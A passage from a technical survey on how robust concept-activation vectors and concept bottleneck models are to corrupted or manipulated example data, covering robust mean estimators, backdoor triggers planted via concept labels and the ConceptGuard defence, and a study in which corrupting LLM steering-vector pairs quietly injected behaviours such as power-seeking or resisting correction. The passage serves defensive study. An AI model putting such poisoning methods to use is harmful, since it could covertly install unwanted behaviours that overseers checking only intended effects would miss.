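to the variance. In the 512-dimensional attack, δ is 4.5 and ε is 0.2, so the altered pictures add about 100 to a variance that would normally be 1. Each picture's distance from the centre looked normal, but ten pictures displaced in the same direction are conspicuous. If the attacker scatters them in random directions instead, the filter may miss them, but their effects on the mean largely cancel out.

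Step 3 requires the analyst to know how much clean data varies, and step 1 requires enough examples to measure it. Diakonikolas and Kane give the number needed as proportional to d/ε² if the clean activations have Gaussian-like tails, and roughly d/ε if they have bounded variance. Here d is the number of dimensions and ε is the contamination fraction. Ignoring constants, 512 dimensions and a contamination fraction of 0.2 require 12,800 examples under the first assumption and 2,560 under the second. The last convolutional layer of ResNet50 has 100,352 dimensions, so it requires about 2.5 million examples under the first assumption at the same contamination fraction.

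With too few examples, even clean data appears by chance to vary much more in some directions than in others. *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study* (Anderson and Phillips, 2025) examines this problem. For 50 clean examples in 512 dimensions, the largest measured variance is about (1 + √(512/50))², or 17.6, although the true variance is 1 in every direction. The filter's usual threshold for a suspicious variance is about 2, so it always finds a suspicious direction and keeps deleting examples until very few are left.

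They replaced the threshold with one that depends on n, the number of examples:

(1 + √(d/n) + 10/√n)²

For 50 pictures and 512 dimensions, this is about 31.5. They also adapted quantum entropy scoring, a related method that scores each example by its distance along all the stretched directions at once, not just the most stretched one. The next table shows each method's average error in 500 dimensions when a tenth of the points were corrupt. The mean of the clean points alone would be off by about 1.05 in the larger set (450 clean points) and 1.67 in the smaller one (180 clean points).

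| Method | Error, 500 points | Error, 200 points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mean | 2.47 | 2.74 |
| Spectral filter, usual threshold | 13.49 | 17.06 |
| Spectral filter, adapted threshold | 1.07 | 1.69 |
| Quantum entropy scoring, usual threshold | 20.81 | 20.88 |
| Quantum entropy scoring, adapted threshold | 1.04 | 1.70 |

An analyst who runs published code with the usual threshold on a small set can therefore get a much worse vector than the plain mean. The adapted versions nearly matched the mean of the clean points, but those points came from the Gaussian distribution that the threshold assumes.

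The higher threshold also lets an adaptive attacker move the mean further. By a standard approximation, an attacker who controls ten of the 50 pictures could place them about 11 from the centre without reaching the threshold of 31.5. This would move the mean by about 2.2, enough to turn a concept vector of length 4.5 by 26 degrees. The simpler form of Anderson and Phillips's proof covers at most 16 dimensions per example, or 800 dimensions for 50 pictures.

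### The Lee–Valiant estimator

Lee and Valiant (2022), in *Optimal Sub-Gaussian Mean Estimation in Very High Dimensions*, use distance from a provisional centre:

1. Compute a provisional centre by median of means, using part of the data.
2. Find the examples furthest from that centre.
3. Average the remaining examples, counting each discarded one as if it lay at the provisional centre.

With ten pictures at (0, 20), the provisional centre is probably near (3.2, 4). The clean pictures are about 4 away from it and the altered ones about 16 away, so the method correctly discards the ten altered ones. Ignoring the pictures reserved for step 1, the result is (3.84, 0.8) and the sensitivity is 3. Anderson and Phillips prefer a simplified version that drops the distant examples altogether, which gives (4, 0) and restores the original sensitivity of 4.

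In the 512-dimensional attack, the method fails for the same reason as distance screening, because the altered pictures lie closer to the shifted centre than the clean ones do. If the simplified version drops ten clean pictures, all ten altered ones remain among the 40 left, and the shift grows from 4.5 to 5.7. Anderson and Phillips saw the same pattern in simulations, where the simplified version did about as badly as the plain mean, or worse, when the corrupt points formed a tight cluster about as far out as ordinary points. It nearly matched the clean mean when the corrupt points lay ten to twenty times further out.

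Lee and Valiant didn't design the method to resist an attacker, and their proof assumes independent, uncorrupted examples with finite variance. The proof also requires a high "effective dimension", which is the total variance divided by the variance in the most variable direction. They didn't try to keep the constants small, and even at the loosest settings the theorem allows, it applies only to sets of about 28 billion examples or more. The case for using the method on a small contaminated set therefore depends entirely on experiments.

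### Cats mixed with dogs

Anderson and Phillips ran the closest experiment to a corrupted image concept set. They took pictures of cats from CIFAR-10, replaced up to 45 percent of them with pictures of dogs, and tried to recover the mean activation of the cats. Each set had 1,000 pictures, and they used four image networks whose activations had between 512 and 2,048 dimensions.

Quantum entropy scoring came close to the clean mean on all four networks, but it needed an extra rule that stopped it once it had removed more than twice as many pictures as were expected to be corrupt. In similar tests on words, it did much worse without this rule. The spectral filter failed badly despite the adapted threshold, and trimming did much worse than the ordinary mean. The Lee–Valiant estimator was among the best methods on the word data but did not come close to the clean mean on pictures. Increasing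 the number of pictures to 5,000 changed little. Even at 512 dimensions, only quantum entropy scoring and median of means consistently beat the ordinary mean.

The success of median of means is surprising, because nearly every random group should have contained dog examples. The result would make sense if those examples were next to each other in the data, so that they filled one or two groups and left the others clean.

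On clean example sets, which contained only pictures of cats, no robust method did noticeably better than the ordinary mean, and the spectral filter tended to do worse. Using a robust estimator routinely therefore brings no noticeable benefit on clean sets and may reduce accuracy.

No estimator beat the ordinary mean when the researchers deleted the most extreme simulated points in one direction instead of adding any. Deleting the top fifth moves the mean by only 0.35 standard deviations. But a company that picks its 50 favourite pictures from 5,000 has in effect deleted 99 percent of them, and that can move the mean by 2.7 standard deviations. No method in this section can restore the missing pictures, because the analyst never receives them.

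### Corrupted steering data

Anderson and colleagues ran the most thorough test of robust estimation on concept vectors, using language models. They computed steering vectors for the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B, Mistral 7B and OLMo 2 7B. The vectors covered six behaviours from Anthropic's evaluation data: coordinating with other AIs, favouring immediate reward, seeking power, seeking wealth, resisting shutdown and resisting correction. For each behaviour, they used 800 contrasting pairs to compute the vector and another 200 to test it. They mainly measured how strongly the steered model preferred the answer that shows the behaviour. They corrupted up to 40 percent of the pairs in three ways and repeated each experiment three times.

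The mildest form of corruption was to replace pairs with sentences of random characters. This shortened the vector but barely changed its direction, and it usually had little effect on steering. With up to 30 percent of the pairs corrupted, the Lee–Valiant estimator gave results indistinguishable from those with clean data.

Next, they swapped the two labels within some of the pairs. Steering weakened noticeably for most behaviours once the share of swapped pairs passed 20 percent. Here too the vector mostly became shorter, as one would expect from the arithmetic. If a fraction ε of the pairs is swapped at random, then on average

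corrupted vector = (1 − 2ε) × clean vector

so 30 percent leaves a vector 0.4 times as long. The Lee–Valiant estimator nearly restored clean performance except at 40 percent. It did this by recovering much of the lost length, while the angle stayed about the same as without it.

The most damaging corruption replaced pairs with pairs for a different behaviour. This changed the vector's direction and could also make the model show the injected behaviour. The outcome depended on the cosine between the clean vectors for the two behaviours. The vectors for coordinating with other AIs and resisting correction point in largely opposite directions, with a cosine of −0.67. Mixing resisting-correction pairs into the coordination set weakened the intended effect and strengthened the injected one, and the Lee–Valiant estimator largely undid both changes. On Mistral and OLMo, the same mixture weakened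 the intended behaviour without strengthening the injected one, but the researchers describe such differences between models as the exception.

The estimator became unreliable when the two behaviours were similar. For example, the vectors for wealth-seeking and power-seeking have a cosine similarity of 0.77. When the researchers mixed power-seeking pairs into the wealth-seeking data, the Lee–Valiant vector ended up closer to power-seeking than the ordinary mean did. They attribute this to the estimator treating genuine wealth-seeking examples as outliers. In most other pairings of similar behaviours, the estimator still reduced the injected effect.

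Steering withstood all three kinds of corruption up to about 10 to 20 percent, even with the ordinary mean. But a user who checks only the intended behaviour would find it nearly intact and might not notice that the corrupted data had also introduced another one. Scores on a 100-question knowledge test barely changed, so checking general ability would not reveal the problem either.

Most of the other robust estimators, including median of means, quantum entropy scoring and coordinate-wise pruning, gave vectors that performed much like the corrupted mean. Quantum entropy scoring, the best method on cats and dogs, often identified no outliers. Taking a robust mean of the differences within each pair did not consistently improve the results.

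To test whether 800 pairs were too few, the researchers repeated part of the experiment with 8,068. The results became steadier, but corruption still did damage, and the Lee–Valiant estimator still removed only part of it. They conclude that small data isn't the only cause and suspect that the activations don't have the Gaussian shape the methods assume. But even the larger set may be too small to rule out sample size as the explanation, because the d/ε² rule requires about 100,000 examples at 20 percent contamination for the 4,096 dimensions they give as typical of these models.

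The two studies disagree about which estimator is best, so an analyst can't choose one by reputation. A sensible check is to mix 10 or 20 percent of another concept into a trusted concept set at the layer of interest and see which estimator recovers the clean vector.

### No direct test on TCAV

No published experiment seems to have run TCAV with any of these estimators on a deliberately corrupted concept set. Some work on concept vectors uses the word "robust", but in a weaker sense. *A High-Resolution Landscape Dataset for Concept-Based XAI* (2026) applies a method called Robust TCAV to networks that predict where species occur. The method uses the plain difference of means as its vector, which the paper describes as less sensitive to noise in the concept data than a linear classifier's normal. *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) likewise calls the difference of means more robust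 to perturbations than classifier-based vectors, citing earlier work. That may well be true of ordinary noise, but one sufficiently extreme picture can still turn a difference of means in any direction.

A robust mean is also not a direct replacement for a classifier. *Probing the Probes* (2025) compares mean-based and classifier-based vectors for 148 concepts. They were almost identical on average with 10 training examples, but represented different things with 50. An analyst who switches from a classifier to robust means will therefore see the vector change even on a clean set. Comparing the robust vector with the ordinary difference of means isolates the effect of outliers.

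### From steering pairs to concept pictures

The steering results would carry over to TCAV if this argument held for image concept sets:

1. Most examples in each set are unaltered.
2. The altered examples differ from the unaltered ones in a way that the estimator can detect.
3. The set is large enough for the number of dimensions.
4. So the robust vector is close to the vector that clean examples would give.

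The size requirement is hard to meet. The steering experiments had roughly one pair for every five dimensions. A set of 50 pictures has one picture for every ten dimensions in a 512-dimensional layer, and one for every 2,000 in the last convolutional layer of ResNet50. Averaging each feature in that layer over its 49 positions reduces the activation to 2,048 numbers, the form Anderson and Phillips used. But it discards information about where in the picture the concept appears. Larger sets are possible when software collects the pictures. *Knowledge graphs for empirical concept retrieval* (2024) tests 30, 50, 200 and 1,000 examples per concept.

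Not every dimension counts equally, however. *Outlier Robust Mean Estimation with Subgaussian Rates via Stability* (2020) proves an error bound for methods such as spectral filtering in which the two main terms are, up to constants,

√(total variance / n) + √(largest variance × ε)

If activations vary mainly along a few dozen directions, the first term can be small even in a layer with thousands of dimensions. In the idealised 512-dimensional layer, however, the first term is 3.2 for 50 pictures, while the second is only 0.45 at 20 percent contamination. With so few pictures, sampling error accounts for most of the bound, and no robust method can remove it.

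How well an estimator can pick out the clean pictures depends on how varied they are. Most of these methods assume that clean activations form a single cluster, but a good set of stripes includes cloth, wallpaper and fish, which may form several. Anderson and Phillips simulated clean data with three equal clusters and found that the spectral filter and two other methods deteriorated as contamination grew, possibly because they discarded a whole clean cluster. A non-concept set of random pictures is even more varied. The corruption can also resemble the concept. The Lee–Valiant estimator made the vector worse when power-seeking examples were mixed into a wealth-seeking set, and spotted cloth among striped cloth is probably more like that case than like corruption with random characters.

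The kinds of corruption that the estimator handled best also matter less for TCAV. Random characters and swapped labels mostly shortened the steering vector, which weakens steering directly. The vector's length has no effect on a TCAV score, which uses only the signs of the sensitivities. However, a shorter difference makes sampling error relatively larger. With 50 pictures on each side in the 512-dimensional layer and a true difference of 4, the expected cosine between the computed vector and the true direction is about 0.66. Swapping a fifth of the labels lowers it to about 0.47. A robust estimator that restores the length without correcting the angle, as happened with swapped labels, would not change the TCAV score.

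Robust estimation requires a clean majority of examples. That is plausible when a public collection has many contributors and only a few are careless or dishonest, or when wrong labels affect a small share of the pictures. But token pushing, a shared background and a flattering contrast each shift a whole set, and no breakdown point is high enough to protect against that.

Spectral filtering relies on the principle, stated in *Streaming Algorithms for High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2022), that small modifications of well-behaved data can't move the mean far without noticeably changing the variance. But an attacker who moves all 50 activations by the same amount changes the mean without changing the variance. Token pushing, which draws the activations towards a common point, may even reduce the variance, and the filter checks only for excess variance.

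The defender could restore a clean majority by adding more than 50 trusted pictures of stripes to the 50 altered ones. But a defender with that many trusted pictures can compute the vector from those alone.

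## Robust concept learning: which disturbance each training method withstands

A robust estimator changes only how an analyst averages activations. Other methods change the learning itself, either by training the classifier behind a concept vector differently or by preparing a concept bottleneck model for bad labels. Researchers call many of these methods "robust", but they use the word for at least four different things:

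| Robust to | The result changes little when |
|---|---|
| The random seed | the analyst repeats the calculation with other random examples or another random starting point |
| Noise | the examples or labels contain random errors that nobody chose |
| Altered test inputs | someone alters the pictures to which the analyst applies the finished vector or model |
| Altered concept examples | someone alters, mislabels or selects the examples that define the concept |

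A manipulated example set is a disturbance of the last kind, but published work doesn't always distinguish the four. *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models* (Sinha, Huai and colleagues, 2022) cites Brown and Kvinge's work as evidence that small changes to the input can upset concept explanations. In token pushing, however, the attacker changes the concept pictures and leaves the photographs under study alone. Evidence that a method withstands one disturbance is little evidence that it withstands another. For example, averaging over many random non-concept sets makes a score almost independent of the random seed but doesn't undo token pushing.

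### Random seeds

Soni, Shah and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial TCAV*, noticed that the usefulness of a concept vector depended heavily on which random examples they happened to draw. Their remedy, Adversarial CAV, has three steps:

1. Change every concept and non-concept example slightly, so that the network becomes more confident in the class it already predicts.
2. Train a linear classifier on the activations of the changed examples.
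3. Repeat this with ten draws of non-concept examples and average the ten vectors.

The first step uses the same arithmetic as many attacks on classifiers, but in the opposite direction:

new pixels = old pixels + ε × sign(gradient of the predicted class's score)

Here ε is a small step size. The network usually predicts different classes for concept and non-concept examples, so the change moves the two groups apart and leaves a wider gap for the boundary.

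To test the vectors, Soni and colleagues adapted three image classifiers to 20 ImageNet classes. They computed a vector for fins, sorted the test pictures by it, and measured how many pictures of great white and tiger sharks they retrieved. They did the same for tails with two classes of cats. The table gives the mean recall over 50 random seeds, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Network and concept | Ordinary vector | Adversarial CAV |
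|---|---|---|
| VGG16, fins | 18.35% (11.08) | 76.83% (3.44) |
| VGG16, tail | 51.92% (20.85) | 80.60% (6.4) |
| ResNet18, fins | 43.89% (19.28) | 62.34% (6.04) |
| ResNet18, tail | 67.26% (14.79) | 77.11% (4.17) |
| AlexNet, fins | 36.87% (22.16) | 64.72% (11.02) |
| AlexNet, tail | 41.79% (14.56) | 60.06% (5.23) |

Averaging may account for most of the reduction in spread. The mean of ten independent results has a standard deviation √10 times smaller than that of a single result, which would reduce 20.85 to 6.6 and 11.08 to 3.5. Both figures are very close to what the researchers measured. But they saw no further improvement when they used 100 draws instead of ten, so some of the remaining variation must have another cause. They did not report results for averaging without the adversarial step, which would have separated the two effects.

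They also tried drawing the non-concept activations only from directions perpendicular to the concept activations. According to the abstract, this refinement reduced the spread for tails to 6.4 points, but in the results table the spread is 6.4 without it and 12.88 with it.

The large rise in recall doesn't establish that the vector represents fins more accurately. If the network classifies the fin pictures as sharks, the first step makes them more shark-like to the network. The resulting vector may then represent sharks in general, which would also raise recall on a test that counts retrieved sharks.

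Adversarial CAV offers no obvious protection against a manipulated concept set. All ten classifiers train on the same concept pictures, so averaging them does not remove the attacker's shift. The adversarial step might weaken or strengthen that shift, depending on which class the network predicts for the altered pictures, but Soni and colleagues did not test this.

### Random noise in the activations

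The difference of means, which Pahde and colleagues call a pattern-based vector, has a simple kind of robustness to noise. If every activation contains some error, the vector changes by

average error in the concept set − average error in the non-concept set

Pahde and colleagues prove that random errors with a mean of zero don't change the expected vector if they are independent of the concept label. In a small simulation where the two clouds of points overlapped, a linear support vector machine gave a different direction for each random seed, while the difference of means consistently gave the correct direction.

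An attacker breaks the assumption that the disturbance is independent of the label. Suppose a disturbance raises the second number in the two-number layer by 3. If it affects all the pictures, the means move to (4, 3) and (0, 3), the vector is still (4, 0), and the sensitivity is still 4. If it affects only the striped pictures, the vector becomes (4, 3) and the sensitivity falls to 1.

When only the concept pictures are grainy, as in Brown and Kvinge's noise test, adding similar grain to the non-concept pictures should cancel much of the effect. This is an easy precaution when the two sets differ in image quality, but it won't counter token pushing, which moves activations in a direction the analyst doesn't know.

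The more accurate direction is still useful on clean data. Pahde and colleagues trained VGG16 on skin-lesion pictures in which a printed timestamp had become a shortcut to the diagnosis, then used concept vectors to make the network rely on it less. Before the correction, 62 percent of the relevance in the network's pixel maps fell on the timestamp. Vectors from four kinds of linear classifier reduced this to between 54 and 60 percent, and the difference of means reduced it to 26 percent. However, the researchers recommend classifiers for uses that depend on separating examples, such as bottleneck models built from concept vectors.

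### Fewer assumptions about the network

Two other methods are robust in a way the table does not cover, because they depend less on the network behaving linearly. *Robust Semantic Interpretability* (Pfau, Young and colleagues, 2021) introduces Robust CAV, which does not use TCAV's gradient. Instead, it moves an input's activation a fixed distance along the concept vector, runs the rest of the network, and records how much the class probability changes. A gradient gives only the slope at the starting point, so it misses changes in slope further along the vector.

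Robust CAV was tested on pictures of lymph-node tissue. The researchers raised the contrast of the cancerous pictures in the training data so that the network would learn to use contrast, then changed the contrast of individual test pictures by 3 percent and measured how much each prediction moved. Given two pictures, Robust CAV correctly identified the one whose prediction moved more 92 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for TCAV, which is no better than guessing. On pictures of clothing with artificial textures, Robust CAV was right 64 percent of the time and TCAV 53 percent. These tests used single pictures, whereas Kim and colleagues designed TCAV to describe whole classes.

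Pfau and colleagues also replaced the t-test with a permutation test, which shuffles the labels that mark pictures as concept or non-concept examples. The analyst computes a vector from each of many shuffled sets and counts how often its score is at least as far from neutral as the real vector's. This compares the real vector with meaningless ones, which the t-test does not do. To measure false positives, the researchers paired concepts with classes that seemed unrelated, such as colours with aprons and textures with great white sharks. Every result was significant under TCAV's t-test. Under the permutation test, 5 percent of the colour results and 13 percent of the texture results were significant, and none were after a correction for multiple testing. The researchers chose the unrelated classes by intuition, so a few of the false positives could have been real associations.

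A permutation test protects against chance results, but a manipulated example set doesn't rely on chance. Corgi pictures with honeycomb-like activations differ systematically from other pictures. Shuffling the labels destroys that difference, so the vector trained on the original labels would probably stand out from those trained on shuffled labels and pass the test.

Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, drop the assumption that a concept has a single direction. A network that distinguishes zebras, tigers, lions and cows has no reason to put zebras and tigers on the same side of a flat boundary, so striped animals may form two separate clusters. The method therefore represents a concept by a region of activation space, which can consist of several clusters. For any point, it compares two densities:

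density = average closeness to the concept examples − average closeness to the non-concept examples

Closeness falls from 1 towards 0 as the distance grows. The concept region is roughly where the density is positive, but in practice a classifier with curved boundaries determines it. The TCAR score is the share of a class's inputs whose activations lie in that region.

The researchers compared these scores with the share of pictures in each class that show the concept according to human labels. The correlations were:

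| Data | TCAR | TCAV |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Heartbeats | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| Birds | 0.86 | 0.52 |

The comparison favours TCAR because its score, like the human labels, measures whether a concept is present in a class. TCAV measures whether the concept raises the class score, and a network can encode yellow wings without using them to identify a species.

Crabbé and van der Schaar report that their explanations withstand adversarial perturbations and background shifts. Unlike a difference of means, the density formula also limits the effect of a few altered examples. Each of 50 concept examples contributes at most 1/50, so altering five changes the density at any point by at most 0.1, however far the attacker moves them.

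The limit is less reassuring in a large layer, where most points are far apart and the densities are already small. An attacker could place a few altered examples among the zebra activations and so bring zebras into the region for an unrelated concept. If the attacker alters every concept example, the whole region moves.

### Noisy concept labels in bottleneck models

Concept bottleneck models depend on their example labels throughout training. In *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Park, Mun and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of wrong labels. They flipped each yes-or-no concept label, such as "grey back", independently with a fixed probability in two datasets, one of 200 bird species with 112 concepts and one of animal photographs. The table gives the accuracy of the final answers with and without their recommended training method.

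| Labels flipped | Birds, ordinary | Birds, recommended | Animals, ordinary | Animals, recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 74.3% | 79.0% | 86.5% | 87.8% |
| 20% | 50.4% | 54.2% | 82.3% | 85.7% |
| 40% | 4.0% | 5.0% | 41.9% | 46.5% |

The concept predictions seem to hold up much better than the final answers. With 40 percent of the labels flipped, the bird model still predicted 85.4 percent of the concepts correctly, compared with 96.5 percent after clean training. But the damage was concentrated in the roughly 23 percent of concepts that were especially susceptible. The model predicted only 39.6 percent of these correctly, compared with 98.6 percent of the others. For 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts that most influenced the answer were all susceptible.

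Flipped labels are a particular problem for rare concepts. If 100 of 1,000 pictures show a grey back and 40 percent of the labels flip, 60 correct "yes" labels remain and 360 false ones appear, so only 14 percent of the pictures labelled "grey back" show one.

The first of the remedy's two stages is sharpness-aware minimization, a training method that favors weights where small changes barely increase the error. Such weights are less likely to fit individual wrong labels. In the bird collection, the method raised accuracy by 4.7 points with clean labels but by only 1.0 point at 40 percent noise. In the animal collection, the gain grew with the noise, from about 1 point to almost 5. In both collections, the method recovered less than half of the accuracy lost at 40 percent noise.

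In the second stage, an expert corrects some of the predicted concepts for each new picture, starting with the least certain predictions. Park and colleagues report that this order improves accuracy, because predictions for susceptible concepts tend to be uncertain. But corrections can't fully repair a badly trained model. When the researchers replaced every predicted concept with its true value, the model trained on clean labels reached 99.8 percent accuracy, while the model trained with 40 percent noise reached only 53.1 percent.

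Random label flips are also easier to notice than a deliberate pattern. Suppose an attacker adds the label "bone spur" to every training X-ray from one type of machine. The model can learn this rule perfectly and will then confidently predict bone spurs on new X-rays from those machines. An expert who reviews the least certain predictions first would reach these last.

### Altered test inputs

Several defences protect a finished vector or model against altered pictures. Soni and colleagues tested this kind of protection by altering test pictures until the network misclassified them, then measuring how far the pictures' activations had moved from the concept vector. The activations of the altered pictures stayed closer to the Adversarial CAV than to the ordinary vector. They did not alter the concept examples.

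Sinha and colleagues consider an attacker who alters an X-ray so that a bottleneck model reports bone spurs but gives the same arthritis grade. A doctor who sees a plausible grade may not suspect the explanation, and might order treatment for bone spurs that don't exist. The attacker can also remove concepts, or add some and remove others at once. The researchers found that concepts were easier to attack when the model learned concepts and final answers together from the start. They therefore train only the concept part for the first half of training and the whole model afterwards, and combine this with adversarial training, which includes attacked images in the training data.

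Adversarial training teaches a model to keep giving the labelled answer when someone disturbs the image, so it relies on correct labels. If an attacker has tampered with the concept labels, the same training would make the model's wrong answers more resistant to disturbance.

In *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability*, Sridhar (2026) examines the step from concepts to the final answer. If this step is linear, a short formula gives a lower limit on how far the concept values have to move before another class wins:

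smallest change = lead of the current class / length of the difference between the two classes' weights

The proposed defence, SPECTRA, adds a penalty during training whenever this kind of change is small. Sridhar tested it on 15 bird species with 312 concepts:

| Strength of the penalty | Accuracy | Reported change needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.2% | 0.46 |
| 0.079 | 70.7% | 1.97 |
| 0.083 | 70.2% | 14.30 |
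| 0.092 | 60.2% | 236 |
| 0.100 | 61.6% | 4,250 |

The abstract reports that the change needed rose from 0.46 to over 4,200 and that accuracy fell by no more than 2.2 percent, but these results come from different settings. At the setting that reached 4,250, accuracy fell by more than ten points. At the setting Sridhar recommends, 0.083, accuracy fell by 2 points and the change needed was 14.30.

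The largest values can't be literal distances in concept space. Each of the 312 concepts has a value between 0 and 1, so no two points in that space can be further apart than √312, or about 17.7. A model that gives different answers for different birds must therefore change its answer within that distance.

A likely explanation is that the paper's main attack algorithm searches for a change that leaves all the other classes exactly tied, just behind the attacker's chosen class. That change can be much larger than the shortest one that would work. The figure of 14.30 could be too high for the same reason. Attacks on real pictures would settle the question, and Sridhar shows two examples in which an altered picture fooled the ordinary model but not the defended one.

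None of these three tests involves altered concept examples. The tests matter to someone who trusts the example set but expects an attacker to tamper with later inputs.

### ConceptGuard and the certified trigger size

*Guarding the Gate* (Lai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) defends bottleneck models against deliberately altered concept labels. It considers an attacker who chooses a group of trigger concepts, such as "olive eyes", sets them to fixed values in 5 percent of the training examples, and changes the class label of those examples to a target class. The trained model works normally until the same combination of concept values appears, and then it tends to predict the target class.

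The ConceptGuard defence clusters concepts by the meaning of their names, trains a separate classifier on each cluster, and takes a majority vote. A classifier trained only on beak concepts can't learn a trigger made of eye concepts.

The vote provides a guarantee for small triggers. Suppose that without the trigger, N₁ classifiers vote for the winning class and N₂ for the runner-up. Each trigger concept belongs to one group, so e trigger concepts can affect at most e classifiers. In the worst case, each of these switches from the winner to the runner-up:

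votes for the winner ≥ N₁ − e

votes for the runner-up ≤ N₂ + e

The winner keeps its place as long as N₁ − e is at least N₂ + e, which means

e ≤ (N₁ − N₂) / 2

This limit is the certified trigger size. If the runner-up would win a tie, the analyst first subtracts 1 from the difference in votes. With ten groups and a vote of nine to one, the answer is safe from any trigger of up to four concepts, or three if the runner-up wins ties.

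The guarantee covers the trigger but not the false class labels. The attacker relabels 5 percent of the training examples, and those false labels reach every classifier, including the ones whose groups contain no trigger concept. The votes N₁ and N₂ must therefore come from classifiers trained with the same false labels. If those labels already make the vote wrong, the guarantee only ensures that the trigger won't change it.

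Lai and colleagues tested triggers of 20 concepts with four groups for birds, and 17 concepts with six groups for other animals. Even a unanimous vote of four or six classifiers certifies robustness to at most two or three trigger concepts, so the guarantee covers none of the measured results. The table shows how often the attack succeeded. CAT+ is a stronger version of the attack that chooses its trigger concepts more carefully.

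| Data and attack | No defence | Main setting | Worst of 3 to 10 groups | Ten groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, CAT | 44.7% | 11.6% | 30.8% | 10.2% |
| Birds, CAT+ | 89.7% | 17.2% | 42.8% | 19.3% |
| Animals, CAT | 48.2% | 13.7% | 48.8% | 3.7% |
| Animals, CAT+ | 63.8% | 9.2% | 67.5% | 5.2% |

The defence usually helped a great deal, and it didn't reduce accuracy when there was no attack. For birds, that accuracy rose from 81.7 to 83.0 percent. But the benefit varied irregularly with the number of groups. For animals, the CAT attack was at least as effective against the defence with four groups as against no defence, and so was CAT+ against the defence with five.

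With so many trigger concepts, most groups probably contained several of them. The protection may therefore come from each classifier learning only part of the trigger, which is a weaker signal than the whole. An adaptive attacker could exploit this by choosing a trigger with several strong concepts in every group. The groups depend on the concept names, so anyone who knows the clustering method can reconstruct them. Lai and colleagues did not test such an attacker. They acknowledge that in specialised fields, similar wording may be a poor guide to which concepts belong together.

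### Voting over groups of concept examples

ConceptGuard splits the concepts, but an analyst could split the examples of a single concept in the same way. This application is a derivation and not a tested defence. For a set of 50 striped pictures, it would work as follows:

1. Assign the pictures to ten fixed groups of five, and give each group its own non-concept pictures.
2. Compute a concept vector and a TCAV score from each group alone.
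3. Record whether each score is above or below 0.5, and take a majority vote.

Each picture belongs to one group, so four altered pictures can spoil at most four of the ten groups. If the six clean groups all yield the result that stripes count in favour of "zebra", that result gets at least six of the ten votes, whatever the attacker did to the other groups. A fifth altered picture could produce a tie.

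The analyst doesn't know which groups are clean, but the observed vote is enough for a guarantee. If v of the ten groups agree, up to v − 6 altered pictures can't have decided the result:

| Groups that agree | Altered pictures the majority is sure to withstand |
|---|---|
| 10 | 4 |
| 9 | 3 |
| 8 | 2 |
| 7 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 |

This guarantee doesn't depend on the number of dimensions, the shape of the activations or the size of the alteration, all of which limit robust estimators. A vote only has to protect the final answer, whereas median of means has to protect every number in the activation.

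The groups have to be separate, however. If all ten share one non-concept set, an attacker who alters that set corrupts every group. The same happens if the analyst rescales the activations using statistics from all 50 pictures. Each picture's group assignment also has to stay fixed when a file changes. If the analyst sorts the files by name and cuts the list into tens and fives, one file inserted near the top could move a picture across every boundary below it. Giving each picture a permanent number when it arrives avoids this.

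Separate groups also help screen out meaningless concepts, which often pass the t-test. If the votes from ten groups of random pictures are decided by chance, nine or more match only about 2 percent of the time.

The drawback is that each vector comes from very few pictures. By the 1/N rule, a mean of five pictures has ten times the variance of a mean of 50. In the 512-dimensional layer with a true difference of 4, a vector from five concept and five non-concept pictures has an expected cosine of about 0.27 with the true direction, against 0.66 with 50 of each. The five-picture vector is nearly useless for steering a model or ranking pictures.

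The yes-or-no votes are less affected, because only errors along the gradient can change them. If the cosine between the gradient and the true concept direction is 0.2, a clean group gets the sign of the sensitivity right about 90 percent of the time. Without an attack, the majority is almost always right. If two spoiled groups both vote the wrong way, at least six of the other eight must be right, which happens about 96 percent of the time. With four spoiled groups, all six clean ones must be right, which happens only about 52 percent of the time.

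Smaller groups can do better in this example. With 25 groups of two pictures, each clean group is right only 79 percent of the time, but four altered pictures spoil only four of the 25 votes, so the majority is right about 98 percent of the time. This requires the difference of means, since a linear classifier trained on two pictures of each kind would be unreliable. Real photographs with varying gradients could also change the figures.

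Voting fails when the attacker alters every example. After token pushing in the two-number layer, with a standard deviation of 1 in each direction, each group of five would have about an 87 percent chance of giving the false result that stripes count against "zebra". A large majority of groups would therefore normally give the false result.

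## Human review and control of where examples come from

Voting and robust estimation need mostly clean examples, and a consistency check needs a source that the attacker couldn't reach. No calculation on the example set alone can confirm these conditions, so somebody has to look at the pictures and keep track of the files. For a set of striped pictures, there are three questions to answer:

- Content: does each picture show stripes?
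- Composition: do the pictures have anything else in common that the non-concept pictures lack?
- Integrity: is each file the one that somebody approved?

Reviewers can check the content and composition of an example set by looking at it. Fifty photographs of striped towels on a beach, for example, pass on content because they all show stripes, but fail on composition because they also all show towels and a beach. Reviewers can't check integrity by looking, because a replaced file can look exactly like the original, but a computer can check it by comparing short codes computed from the files. This comparison detects only changes made after the set was approved, so it misses any made earlier.

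### Wrong labels and vague concepts

Reviewers are fairly good at finding wrong labels if they look at every picture. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels in ten well-known collections and showed flagged examples to five online workers each. They counted a label as wrong if fewer than three workers agreed with it. On average, 51 percent of the flagged labels that the workers checked were wrong. In the validation set of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, the workers rejected 2,916 of 5,440 flagged labels. Those rejected labels made up about 6 percent of the set's 50,000 labels.

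That figure is a lower bound, since nobody looked at the unflagged pictures. For *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) used trained annotators to review all 50,000 pictures and found about 12 percent of the labels wrong. Brown and Kvinge took their corgi pictures from ImageNet, and other analysts can take pictures from any of its 1,000 classes. At a rate of 12 percent, a set of 50 pictures would contain about six wrong labels, although the rate varies between classes and the annotators did not examine the training pictures.

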